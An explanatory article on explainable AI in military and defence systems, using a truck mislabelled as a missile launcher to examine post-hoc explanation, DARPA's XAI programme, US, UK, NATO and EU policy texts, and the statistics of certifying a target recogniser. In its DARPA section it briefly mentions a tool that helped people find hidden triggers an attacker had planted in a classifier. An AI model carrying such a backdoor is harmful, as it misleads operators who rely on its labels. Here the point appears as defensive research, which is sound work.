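# Explainable AI in military and defence systems: what assurance requires and what post-hoc explanation can supply

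## What it means to explain a military AI system

Explainable AI (XAI) is research into ways of telling people why an artificial intelligence system produced a particular output. Armed forces are interested in it because many of the systems they now buy use machine learning, in which a program derives its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Officers still have to answer for what they do with these systems' output.

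Three kinds of system come up often. Automatic target recognition is software that detects and labels possible military targets in sensor data, such as infrared or radar images. It may run on an analyst's workstation or inside a weapon, where a label can start an attack that nobody reviews. A decision-support system gives people recommendations or analysis and formally leaves the decision to them. Some of these systems combine intelligence from many sources into a ranked list of people or buildings for officers to consider as targets. Press investigations into the Israel Defense Forces' use of target-generation systems in Gaza made this kind widely known. *Through a Glass, Darkly* (Marijan, 2025) notes that Israel has released little about how they work. Israel denies that AI selects targets there without human involvement.

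Large language models, neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text, can draft plans and summarise reports. Their prose is fluent, which makes mistakes hard to spot. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026), who write for non-technical readers in the military, warn that AI can behave confidently even when it is wrong.

### Rules, weights and a truck

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The definition does not require machine learning, and most such weapons in service use little or none, as Wood (2024) points out in *Explainable AI in the military domain*. An anti-radiation missile homes in on the radio emissions of radars and jammers. Some anti-tank munitions respond to the seismic or acoustic signature of heavy vehicles. A close-in weapon system, the rapid-firing gun that defends a ship against missiles,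 relies mainly on an object's speed and heading. An engineer can explain why the gun fired by pointing to the rule it followed, without needing a research programme to find that rule. The rule may still be a bad one, and following it could one day lead the gun to shoot down the wrong aircraft.

A neural network contains no such rule. An infrared picture enters it as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. The first layer multiplies these numbers by weights, adds up the products and typically replaces any negative sum with zero. The next layer does the same with the results, and so on through the network, until the last layer yields one total, z, for each label the model knows. A final formula turns the totals into scores between 0 and 1. With only two labels it reads:

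score(launcher) = e^z(launcher) / (e^z(launcher) + e^z(truck))

During training, an automatic procedure adjusts millions of weights in small steps until the model labels most of the example images correctly. No person chooses any single weight or gives it a meaning.

Anyone who has the file can therefore read every number in the network, repeat the arithmetic and arrive at the same score without knowing why it is high. Sheh and Monteath (2018) point out in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* that any program could "explain" itself by printing the contents of its memory at every instruction, and a network could print all its weights and intermediate results, but for anything beyond a trivial problem nobody could understand or use the printout. An article in The Forge, an Australian defence website, notes that a trained model has no line of code of the form "if X then do Y".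 Wood adds that opacity has two sources. Some systems have too many interacting parts for a person to work through, though in principle someone could. With machine learning, even the designer may be unable to track what the system has learned or how it gets from an input to an output.

Suppose an infrared recognition model labels a truck beside a road as a missile launcher, with a score of 0.9. If the model's only labels are "truck" and "missile launcher", this score means that its raw output for "missile launcher" exceeded its raw output for "truck" by about 2.2, the natural logarithm of 9. Only trials on vehicles of known identity could establish whether nine in ten such labels are correct.

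Several things might have produced the error. The truck may have carried a long load that resembled a launch tube, or its engine may have been unusually hot. Most of the launchers in the training images may also have stood on one desert range, and this truck on similar ground. *Managing Expectations* (Mohan, 2022) cites a similar case, in which an image classifier recognised horses by the watermarks and copyright tags on the horse pictures in its training set. Any of these causes could produce the same label and the same 0.9, but each needs a different remedy.

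### Explainability and its neighbours

Explainability is the degree to which people with a given role can learn, in terms they can use, why a system produced an output. Four other properties are often called explainability too. For each one, the table uses the truck example to give a case in which that property is present and the rest are missing.

| Property | Meaning | A case with this property alone |
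| --- | --- | --- |
| Explainability | How far people with a given role can learn, in usable terms, why a system produced an output | A separate tool correctly shows the operator that the long load drove the label. The maker keeps the weights secret and has no training records, the network is too large to follow, and the crew cannot foresee the next label. |
| Transparency | How far people can inspect the system's inner workings | The maker hands over every weight of a large network, with no records and no trial results. Nobody can make sense of the file. |
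| Traceability | Documented links from requirements and data to design, tests and outputs, so that others can check them | An auditor can connect the label to a model version, its training set and its test reports. The weights stay sealed, the reason for the label is unknown, and the tests came out erratic. |
| Predictability | How well a trained person can foresee what a system will do in given conditions, with or without knowing why | After hundreds of trials a crew knows that a sealed, undocumented recogniser mislabels trucks at dusk. They have no idea what dusk has to do with it. |
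| Interpretability | How far a person can follow the model's own computation | The model is a short list of rules that anyone could follow, but the maker keeps the list secret and has lost the records behind it. The buyer has run no trials. |

These cases are contrived, and in practice the properties overlap. For example, an engineer who has read a short rule list can usually both explain it and predict its output.

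Predictability needs the words "in given conditions". Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, pairs it with understandability: a system should do what people expect, and for intelligible reasons. He has also observed that nobody can say in advance exactly what an autonomous drone will do while it maps a network of tunnels, because nobody knows what it will meet there. Wood answers that the same goes for a soldier sent into the tunnels, and even for a program with exactly one output for every input. What a user can reasonably ask is what the system will do if it meets a certain situation. (He goes on to argue that for the user this matters more than explanation does.)

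Writers on military AI use "transparency" in different senses. In arms control, it usually means that governments release information to each other or to the public. Marijan calls this "external transparency" and distinguishes it from "internal" transparency, which concerns what a military's own operators can know about a system. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position paper by about fifty researchers (Afroogh, Ahmed et al., 2026), counts a model as transparent only if an observer can understand its whole internal logic, which makes transparency the defining feature of an interpretable model. A ministry that requires "transparency" in a contract without defining it might therefore receive either an interpretable model or just a very large file of model weights.

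### Reasons from inside the system and reasons made afterwards

Sheh and Monteath sort explanations by where their information comes from. An explanation is introspective if it comes from the same process that produced the decision and preserves that process's meaning, as when a ship's gun reports which of its rules it applied. An explanation is a post-hoc rationalisation if it comes from a separate module that observes the system from outside and has no more information than any other observer would. These are the ends of a continuum, since some methods draw partly on a network's internal results.

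A post-hoc explanation is any account of a model's output that a separate procedure produces after the model has been built, without changing the model. Familiar examples are LIME and SHAP, which score parts of the input by their influence on the output, and saliency maps, which show similar scores as colours on an image.

The source of an explanation matters because, as Sheh and Monteath argue, infinitely many explanations fit a single decision, just as infinitely many curves pass through a single data point. Only one of those explanations matches the process that produced the decision. In the truck example, the long load, the hot engine and the desert ground all fit. More images would eliminate some candidates, but in general the only way to find where a rationalisation differs from the model is to probe case after case. The person reading an explanation may not be able to tell whether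 it is a rationalisation or reflects the model's actual process.

The faithfulness of an explanation is the degree to which it describes what actually determined the model's output. Afroogh and colleagues argue that a post-hoc explanation of a black box can never be certain to be faithful, because if a second model matched the first completely, the first would no longer be a black box. This is a fair point about copies of a whole model, but it is less convincing for explanations of a single output, which can leave out nearly everything about the network and still correctly identify the part of the image that raised the model's score for a launcher.

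Explanations also differ in depth. A heat map over the truck shows which pixels mattered, but not how they mattered or how training led the model to rely on them. Sheh and Monteath give the example of an autonomous military agent that mistakes a turtle for a weapon. The people in charge of it would also want to trace the mistake back to the training data, because that could suggest where else the agent will make it. The depth needed depends on the use. Sheh and Monteath accept a plausible rationalisation for a service robot that has surprised its owner, but ask for introspective explanations in forensic and compliance work.

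With language models, it is harder to tell whether an explanation describes the computation behind an output. If a staff officer asks a model why its draft plan sends a convoy by the northern road, the model will immediately give a well-written reason. Afroogh and colleagues call this self-explanation. The reason is more generated text, and nothing guarantees that it describes the computation behind the plan, though it looks introspective because it comes from the same network.

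### Who asks, and what they want to know

After the truck, at least six people could ask "why?", and they would not be asking for the same thing.

- The engineer wants the cause inside the model and its training data: the load, the engine or the ground, and which new images would cure the fault.
- The certifier decides formally whether the system meets set requirements. One truck matters little here. How often does the error occur, in what conditions, and did the tests cover the conditions in which the force will use the system?
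- The operator may have seconds, and needs to know whether to accept this label.
- The commander has to decide beforehand whether to use the system on this mission and within what limits, and has to defend that choice later.
- The legal adviser asks whether an attack that relies on the label can tell military objects from civilian ones. A list of ten questions in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) opens with this worry: can an AI process count as discriminating if nobody can explain its outcome?
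- The investigator arrives after the strike and wants the true cause, along with a record of the model version, the image and what the operator saw on the screen.

Official lists of who needs an explanation are coarser. Turek's July 2021 slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, distinguish developers, who use fine detail to modify a system; service members, who need help with a decision; and regulators, who need decision patterns they can defend. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) adds integrators, who link a system's developers to its users and whom most discussions leave out. In the truck's case, these would be the people who fitted the recogniser into the weapon and the unit's procedures. They might be the only ones who can put an engineer's finding into words an operator can act on.

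### DARPA's programme, 2017–2021

The research effort that made explainable AI prominent focused mainly on operators and analysts. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US Department of Defense, began it in August 2016 with a call for proposals titled *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. According to the call, early AI systems reasoned by logic over fairly readable symbols and could print a trace of their steps, but they were too expensive to build and could not handle real-world complexity. The learning systems that replaced them worked better but were harder to explain. DARPA wanted users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" these learning systems, and gave the example of an intelligence analyst deciding whether to investigate a flagged activity further.

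DARPA's explainable AI program began in May 2017, with eleven teams building systems and a twelfth studying the psychology of explanation. *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, states that an explainable system should convey its rationale, its strengths and weaknesses, and how it will behave in future. The teams followed three strategies. Some altered deep networks to learn features a person could name, some built interpretable models from the start, and others used "model induction", which meant experimenting on a finished black box from outside to infer a simpler approximation of it. The program assumed that the most accurate methods tend to be the least explainable. Gunning and Aha illustrate this expectation with a graph they label notional because it isn't based on measurements.

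Under the evaluation plan, users would do a task with explanations, without them, with partial ones and with a conventional unexplained system, while evaluators measured the users' satisfaction, understanding of the system, performance and trust. DARPA also planned to leave behind a library of software modules for defence and commercial developers, according to the programme's web page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*.

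By July 2021 the studies had involved 12,700 participants, about 10,800 of whom worked through the experiments unsupervised. Turek reports that users preferred systems that gave explanations. Their performance improved only if the task was difficult enough for an explanation to help, and the effort of interpreting one could make performance worse. Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong. The slides give no effect sizes, and the evaluation report they cite dates from May 2019, about halfway through the programme, so these findings should be treated only as DARPA's own summary. Among the more specific engineering results, one technique raised accuracy on a set of aircraft images from 87.5% to 88.9% by comparing the evidence behind a classification with the evidence from training. Another tool helped people find hidden triggers that an attacker had planted in a classifier.

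Other forces took up the idea while the programme ran. Mohan reports that in 2020 the Swedish Defence Research Agency began work for end users, tactical specialists and developers, and that the Indian Navy called for papers on maritime uses.

The programme's reputation has since suffered. Afroogh and colleagues blame it for pushing post-hoc methods into the mainstream and making interpretable models an afterthought. They cite a review of 34 systems published between 2019 and 2021, most of which gave users too little support to understand the AI. Their criticism describes what the field later did better than it describes DARPA's plan, since the 2016 call had asked for interpretable models alongside the other two strategies.

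## What defence policies say about explanation

While DARPA's teams tested explanations on volunteers, defence ministries began to write rules about what people must understand before they use AI. Such a rule might require an explanation of a single output, such as why a recogniser labelled a particular truck a missile launcher. Or it might require people to understand the system, for instance which images trained it, how often it confuses trucks with launchers, and which conditions it hasn't been tried in. Most defence texts require only an understanding of the system. They come closest to requiring explanations of single outputs in a phrase in a British principle, which the ministry then qualifies, and a clause in an American bill that had not become law by late November 2026.

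The texts also differ in how binding they are. A statute binds a ministry until the legislature changes it, while a directive binds the ministry's own people and can be rewritten by the ministry itself. Principles that governments agree among themselves have practical effect only if each government writes them into its own rules.

### The American directive

In February 2020 the US Secretary of Defense adopted five ethical principles, under which the department's AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) reproduces the principles in full, and none of them contains the word "explainable". The closest is "traceable", under which the department will develop and deploy AI so that "relevant personnel possess an appropriate understanding of the technology", how its makers developed it and how people operate it.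 The principle also calls for methods, data sources and design documents that others can inspect and audit. A project team could supply all of this before the recogniser produces any output.

Directive 3000.09 applies to every organisation within the department, including the military services and the combatant commands, when they design, buy, test or use autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Any AI in those weapons must be consistent with the five principles. The directive does not list contractors among the bodies it covers, so it presumably applies to them through their contracts with the department.

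Only one line of the directive's policy section mentions explanation. The Department of Defense requires weapon hardware and software to have appropriate technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". This wording requires that personnel be able to explain the technology and the data, which is different from requiring that they be explainable to operators. An engineer who can describe how the recogniser works in general, and where its training images came from, would seem to meet the requirement even if nobody can explain why the recogniser labelled the truck as it did. The standard also varies with the weapon, because the department ties it to the possible consequences of an unintended attack or of tampering with the system.

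The line could also be read more strictly, as requiring that someone be able to understand a technology's individual outputs. That reading would probably keep deep neural networks out of American weapons altogether, but the same directive covers how the services should make AI in weapons robust, which suggests that the department expected to field such systems.

A separate passage covers the operator's interface. Its stated purpose is to let operators make informed decisions about engaging targets, which could justify a rule about giving reasons, but its requirements are more modest. Trained operators must find the interface readily understandable, for example because it shows which actions are theirs and which are the system's. The interface must also give transparent feedback on the system's status, and there must be clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A screen with a label,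 a status display and an abort button could meet all these requirements, so the operator with seconds to decide about the truck might know exactly what the weapon is about to do but not why.

The Department of Defense evidently knew that testers did not yet have a pass-or-fail test for "appropriate understanding". The directive requires the under secretary for research and engineering and the chief digital and AI officer to work out "concrete, testable requirements" for the ethical principles.

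The directive's strongest control is its requirement that three senior officials approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. A weapon needs approval again if a substantial change to its algorithms, targets or environment takes it outside what the officials approved. The officials could use these reviews to ask who can explain the technology and how well. Some weapons are exempt from the reviews, including guns that defend a crewed ship against incoming missiles under an operator's supervision, but the directive's provision on explainable technology still applies to them.

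The gap in scope is more serious. Directive 3000.09 does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines or any system that is not a weapon system. It therefore covers the truck recogniser inside a missile but apparently not on an analyst's workstation, where the same label could lead indirectly to the same attack. It also seems to exclude software that ranks people or buildings as possible targets. The 2020 principles still cover such software, but their requirement for appropriate understanding is looser.

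The department has written a traceability rule that an auditor could check, though it applies to software development rather than targeting. The rule is part of an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that teams that use AI to write or test code must record the models, their versions and the significant datasets, and include this record in the software's evidence package. A similar rule for the recogniser would let an auditor trace the truck's label to a model version and its datasets, but it would not explain why the recogniser produced that label.

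### Contracts, doctrine and an overdue rewrite

American policy changed quickly in 2026, mostly to speed up the adoption of AI. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed the department to put "any lawful use" language into its contracts for AI services. The instruction binds the officials who write the contracts and, through them, the suppliers. It concerns the limits that a supplier may place on its customer, an issue that led to a public dispute with the AI company Anthropic in February. It sets no standard for explanation. It could still matter indirectly, because a supplier who believed that nobody could explain its model's outputs well enough for targeting would find it hard to forbid that use by contract.

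In April the Pentagon revised its doctrine for joint targeting, the procedure American forces use to decide what to attack. The document is unclassified but unpublished. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, a new chapter describes future systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them. The drafters also acknowledge that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal problems and that the armed forces need unambiguous ethical guidelines, but do not provide any. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Because Directive 3000.09 seems to leave out decision-support systems, targeting doctrine would be an obvious place for a rule about explaining the targets that such systems propose.

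President Trump then directed the military and the national security agencies to adopt AI faster, as Weaver (2026) reported on 8 June in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*. His memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update Directive 3000.09, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. That deadline passed in early September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an updated directive by early December 2026, so the 2023 text is still the latest public version.

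Meanwhile, the Pentagon has gone ahead with organising the forces that would use these weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a memo of 30 November that schedules the first steps towards a single headquarters for the military's drones, with initial operations by October 2027. The milestones she lists include guidance to the forces, career fields for robotics, talks with Congress about legal authorities, and the choice of a commander, but not a new version of Directive 3000.09.

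The public argument over the rewrite has so far been mainly about definitions. A Just Security article calls for the Pentagon to clarify how tightly an operator must define a "specific target group" for a weapon that attacks it to count as semi-autonomous. One open case is whether a swarm of drones sent against a particular tank formation may hunt for the individual tanks if the formation scatters before the drones arrive. The article also raises the question of where AI agents that draft courses of action for a commander would fit in the directive. Its proposals do not address the directive's line on explainable technology. That line covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so moving the boundary between them would mainly change which weapons need senior approval. Bringing targeting agents within the directive would matter more for explanation, because the line would then apply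 to some of the software whose output is hardest to explain.

### The Senate's clause on records

Congress may decide part of this question by law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee added rules on autonomous weapons and military AI to its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets defence policy. The rules largely follow a bill by two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted them. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft encourages the department to make the most of these technologies and would write the directive's review process into law. It also specifies what the directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires of a system. Operators must be able to supervise it, intervene and shut it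 down, controllers must receive adequate monitoring data, and the system must keep records of target selection data and logic.

The data are easy to keep. For the truck, a log could hold the infrared image, the model version, the label, the score of 0.9 and the time. The "logic" is harder to record because the word could mean several things. For a ship's gun, it might be the rule that the gun applied. For a weapon with a neural network, it might mean the procedure around the network, for example that the weapon engages anything that scores above 0.85, which an ordinary log could also record. But it might also mean whatever led the network to give the truck 0.9, which nobody can read directly from the weights. A manufacturer required to record that would probably attach a post-hoc explanation to each record. Investigators might then treat the explanation as the system's actual reasoning, whether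 or not it was faithful to the model. Congress would have to specify in the bill's definitions which meaning it intends.

The Arms Control Association adds that the draft would set up a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The repository could be useful even without explanations for individual outputs. If several units reported that a system had mistaken trucks with long loads for launchers, engineers would have a pattern to investigate.

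A statute would also be harder to undo, because only Congress could repeal a legal duty to keep records, whereas the department can delete the line on explainable technology when it rewrites its directive. In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Field (2026) sees in both chambers' bills an effort to limit the Pentagon's power over policy.

The committee approved the bill by 18 votes to 9, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. On 14 July a vote to begin debate in the full Senate failed by 50 to 46, and eight days later the House of Representatives passed its own version. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* lists a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities among the House's technology provisions. The programme resembles the Senate bill's repository more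 than that bill's clause on records.

After the November elections, which gave Democrats control of both chambers from January, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain and politically complicated. Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reports that the leaders of the two armed services committees were still negotiating a joint text in the last week of November. It is therefore unclear whether the clause on target selection logic will survive, and in what form.

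### Britain's JSP 936

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936, covers much more than weapons. Its examples of software in scope include object recognition for surveillance, tools that help officers choose a course of action, and language models for human resources. It excludes public search engines, predictive text and low-risk uses of office software. The truck recogniser is therefore in scope on the analyst's workstation as well as in the missile.

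The directive is internal policy, not a statute. It binds the ministry's own staff throughout a system's life, from research to disposal, and describes compliance as a task the ministry should share with its suppliers. In it, "must" marks compulsory actions and "should" marks good practice.

One of its five ethical principles is understanding: "AI-enabled systems, and their outputs, must be appropriately understood by relevant individuals". Designers must build in ways to achieve this. The words "and their outputs" go further than anything in Directive 3000.09 and, taken alone, could support a demand to explain the truck's label.

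Paragraphs 59 to 65 elaborate on the principle, but in paragraph 60 the ministry weakens it considerably. It concedes that explaining in human terms how a system reached an individual decision can be difficult or impossible. "What matters is the effectiveness and performance of these systems," it continues, and it therefore calls testing, evaluation, verification and validation critically important. People who cannot explain a particular operation of a system can still learn its overall level of risk and judge from this whether it is safe and worth using.

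This answer is good for the certifier and for a commander planning a mission, and it fits Wood's preference for predictability over explanation. It is less useful to the operator looking at the truck. If trials had shown that the recogniser mislabels one truck in fifty at dusk, the operator would know how far to trust its labels in general, but not whether it had mislabelled this truck, with its long load. An investigator would learn even less from an average error rate.

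The argument in paragraph 60 also depends on tests that resemble the conditions of use. In paragraph 74, the UK Ministry of Defence warns that nobody can expect AI to be reliable outside its operational design domain, the conditions it was designed and tested for, or guarantee that it will be free of errors within it. In war, an enemy will try to push the system out of that domain. Overall risk figures are least reliable then, which is also when an operator most needs another way to check a label.

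The ministry loosens the requirement further by using "should" instead of "must" in places. Project teams must identify every group that deals with the system and analyse what level of understanding each group needs. But the ministry says only that explanations *should* suit those groups and that mechanisms for giving people this understanding *should* be in place, although the principle itself makes such mechanisms compulsory. Teams must also take security, privacy and intellectual property into account. If one of these prevents full visibility, they should find another way to provide sufficient understanding. A team that studied its operators' needs, tested the system thoroughly and recorded why it could not give reasons for individual labels would have a good claim to have complied.

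Paragraph 123 of the directive still calls for explainability in the design of interfaces. Paragraph 42 may be more practical. When AI gives an operator "advice", it recommends that teams identify alternative sources of information and where they come from. In the truck example, that could mean a second sensor or an earlier photograph of the road, which might show the operator that the label was wrong without explaining it.

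Under the directive, an ethical risk assessment must address all five principles, including understanding, and the risk that remains after precautions determines who must approve the project. The most serious cases go to the ministry's second permanent secretary, one of its top civil servants, or in exceptional cases to ministers. AI that plays a part in the use of physical force receives special attention. The ministry accepts that some applications cannot meet every requirement, but the team must then assess and manage the additional risk. A British system whose outputs nobody can explain will therefore often need more senior approval, but the directive contains no general ban on such systems.

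In its cover note, the UK Ministry of Defence describes the directive as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. The ministry planned to write a second part with practical guidance during 2024. In the meantime, it had given staff preliminary material, including a template for a model card (a short standard description of a model) and sets of questions for assurance.

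Each major organisation in the ministry must appoint a senior officer for responsible AI. Its board must also send the second permanent secretary a yearly statement of ethical assurance, with auditable evidence. Paragraph 99, which sets this duty, does not require the statements to be published, so outsiders may learn little from them about how fully the policy is being followed. The ministry promised to review the directive at least every two years, which made a review of the November 2024 edition due by November 2026.

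### NATO and the European Union

NATO's AI strategy of October 2021 lists "explainability and traceability" among its six principles of responsible use. The allies commit to AI applications that are "appropriately understandable and transparent", and they mention review methods, sources and procedures, as well as verification and validation by NATO or national authorities. Like the American principle of traceability, this principle concerns the application and the records around it, so an ally could comply without explaining any individual output.

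The strategy is a political commitment that each ally carries out through its own rules. The UK Ministry of Defence says in JSP 936 that responsible AI processes give allies more assurance about one another's systems, and that a common approach is vital. A British project team, though, works under JSP 936, and an American team building a weapon works under Directive 3000.09.

In 2023 NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board began work on a certification standard that companies and institutions could use to check their AI projects against the alliance's principles. To certify explainability, such a standard would have to specify who must understand the system, what they must be able to do with that understanding, and how an assessor would verify this, since the word "appropriately" leaves all three undefined.

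The European Union's AI Act has the force of law and includes a provision much closer to the truck question. For certain high-risk uses, a person significantly affected by an AI-assisted decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. That explanation need not identify what inside the model caused the output. But Article 2 excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The act would therefore not cover a recogniser that an army uses only for targeting, but it would cover a police force's later use of the same recogniser.

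Defence ministries in the EU therefore rely on national rules and voluntary guidance. In 2025 the European Defence Agency, which helps EU governments cooperate on military capabilities, published *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence*, a white paper that offers non-binding advice to governments and industry.

The last column of the table gives the plainest reading of each text's wording; these readings are not official tests of compliance.

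| Text | Legal force | Wording on explanation | What would count as compliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US AI ethical principles (2020) | Policy for the whole Department of Defense | Relevant personnel have an "appropriate understanding" of technology, development and operation | Training for the people concerned, and methods, data sources and design documents open to audit |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023; rewrite overdue) | Binds the department; covers weapon systems only | Technologies and data sources "explainable by relevant personnel"; interfaces "readily understandable to trained operators" | Staff who can explain the technology and its data, and an interface with clear status, actions and controls |
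| "Any lawful use" instruction (January 2026) | Binds the department's contracting officials, and suppliers through their contracts | None | The required language in contracts for AI services |
| Senate defence bill for 2027 | None unless Congress enacts it | Records of target selection data and logic, in the Arms Control Association's summary | A log of inputs, model version, scores and engagement rules; on a strict reading, also the reason for each selection |
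| JSP 936 (November 2024) | Binds UK Ministry of Defence staff; internal policy | Systems "and their outputs" appropriately understood; paragraph 60 concedes that individual decisions may defy explanation | An analysis of what each group needs to understand, thorough testing, and senior acceptance of the remaining risk |
| NATO AI strategy (2021) | Political commitment by the allies | Applications "appropriately understandable and transparent" | Review procedures and validation by NATO or the ally concerned |
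| EU AI Act (2024) | Binding law, but excludes exclusively military, defence and national security uses | Explanation of the AI's role in certain high-risk decisions | Nothing, for a purely military system |
| European Defence Agency white paper (2025) | Advice only | Guidance on trustworthy AI | No duty to comply |

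## What evidence certification and testing demand

Policies that require only an understanding of the system leave it largely to testers and certifiers to show that a system nobody can fully explain is safe enough to use. For ordinary software, certifiers rely largely on documents that trace each requirement to the code that implements it. A trained network contains no such code, so certifiers have turned to other evidence, mainly about data and test results. They disagree about how much explanations should add to that evidence.

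### From a requirement to a line of code

Engineers who build safety-critical software start with requirements for the whole system and break them down. For a gun that defends a ship, one system-level requirement might be that it never fires at aircraft flying away. From this the engineers derive a high-level software requirement, which specifies what the software must do. In this case, it may treat an object as a threat only if the object is approaching at more than 200 metres per second. A low-level requirement specifies how the software does this, in enough detail that a programmer can turn it into a few lines of code. The software subtracts the latest distance from the previous one, divides by the time between the two measurements, and clears the "threat" flag if the result is 200 or less.

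Testers then check the code against the same requirements. If the distance falls from 5,000 to 4,900 metres in one second, the speed is 100 metres per second and the flag must be clear. If it falls to 4,700 metres instead, the speed is 300 metres per second and the flag may be set. An auditor can follow these links from a requirement to its code and tests, or from any line of code to its requirement. A line with no requirement behind it is suspect.

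DO-178C, the civil standard for airborne software, formalises this method, and military aircraft programmes often use it too. It also requires structural coverage, so the tests together must exercise the whole program. The amount of evidence required depends on the software's assurance level, which ranges from A, where failure could bring down the aircraft, to E, where failure has no effect on safety.

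### Where the chain breaks

For the truck recogniser, a high-level requirement might be that the software labels each vehicle in an infrared image "truck" or "missile launcher", and mislabels no more than one truck in 10,000 as a launcher. The low-level requirement should specify how to tell the two apart, but nobody can write it, which is why the developers trained a network.

In paragraph 139 of JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence acknowledges that machine learning often destroys low-level traceability between requirements and software, in both directions, which makes it hard to be sure that the software meets the system's requirements. An auditor cannot, for example, trace an individual network weight to the requirement it serves. For major and higher-risk systems, the ministry therefore requires a recorded argument for using AI instead of another approach.

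Coverage fails in a different way. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that almost any input exercises every neuron in a network to some degree, so a single test image can achieve 100% coverage. An engineer can still calculate the figure, but it no longer distinguishes thorough from careless testing. They work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, which would have to get such systems certified.

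Much of the recogniser is still ordinary software, including the code that loads the image, applies the threshold and displays the label. Under paragraph 143, the team should trace the requirements for those parts as usual. For the learned part, paragraph 144 instead requires the team to demonstrate that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent of the high-level requirement. A specification of the training data therefore serves much of the purpose of a low-level requirement.

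### What certifiers ask for instead

A data requirement for the recogniser might call for images from the same model of infrared camera the system will carry, showing launchers on sand, grass and forest tracks, and trucks with many kinds of load. The UK Ministry of Defence wants data to be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. For balance, it suggests including more examples of a rare class than the real world would supply. Trucks with long loads are rare, so a training set that matched real traffic might contain only a handful of them.

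The team must also state the operational design domain and how the training and test data are distributed across it. For the truck, the domain could be images taken from 1,000 to 3,000 metres, by day or at dusk, in dry country without heavy rain. Tests must cover the domain, including its edges. The team must show that the system behaves safely on inputs outside it, for example by withholding its label.

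Verification requires data that the developers have not used. Developers train the model on one set of images and use another to judge when it has trained enough, so they have fitted the model, at least indirectly, to both. A separate team therefore keeps a third set for verification. This protects against a model that has merely memorised its training images, but not against a flaw that all three sets share. For example, if all the pictures of launchers came from one desert range, a network that had learned to recognise sand would pass. Dividing a single dataset carefully would not help, because every part would contain the same sand. Paragraph 160 recommends that teams collect verification data separately where possible, which could expose the flaw if they photographed launchers outside the desert.

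A hazard analysis is compulsory, and for machine learning it should cover failures in the data. An analyst who noticed that the training data lacked trucks carrying long loads would record the risk that the recogniser mistakes these trucks for launchers, then report it to the engineers responsible for the whole system. They might require a second sensor to confirm every launcher label.

After the system enters service, its users must monitor both the environment and the model's performance, since a recogniser that worked in dry conditions may do badly when the roads are wet. If the system behaves outside acceptable bounds, they must take it out of use until the appropriate level of the organisation has reviewed it.

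Paragraph 167 of JSP 936, on model development, states that models *should* include appropriate explanations of their output and understandable measures of uncertainty. This is a recommendation, whereas the separate verification data and the hazard analysis are compulsory, so a team short of time would presumably drop the explanations first.

### What a clean run of tests proves

Suppose the verification team shows the recogniser n trucks and it labels every one correctly. Let p be the chance that it calls a truck a launcher, and assume the trials are independent. The chance of a clean run is then:

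(1 − p)^n

The usual 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance of happening. To find it, set (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and take natural logarithms of both sides:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which leaves:

p ≈ 3/n

So 300 clean trials support a claim that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100, and 3,000 support a claim of 1 in 1,000. Meeting the requirement of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials (29,956 without the approximation). A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the team would then need about 47,000 trials to support the same claim.

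A drone watching a busy road could easily film 10,000 trucks in a week. Even if it mistook only one in 10,000 for a launcher, it would still report about one false launcher every week.

Obtaining the images for 30,000 trials is harder than running the software, which can label thousands of images in a minute. Someone has to know what each vehicle really was, and the trials have to be independent. If the team took 30,000 video frames of 100 trucks, successive frames would be nearly identical, and the evidence would be worth closer to 100 trials, with a bound of about 3%. A test range that staged 20 separate encounters a day would need 1,500 days. Simulated images are easier to obtain, but the UK Ministry of Defence warns that an AI system may pick up on different features from the ones a person notices. A simulated truck could look right to an engineer and still lack the features the network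 relies on in real pictures.

Retraining adds to the testing because it produces a different model, and the earlier results don't automatically apply to it. The team can run the stored images again, but the new results aren't independent evidence if the developers have adjusted the model in response to earlier results on those images.

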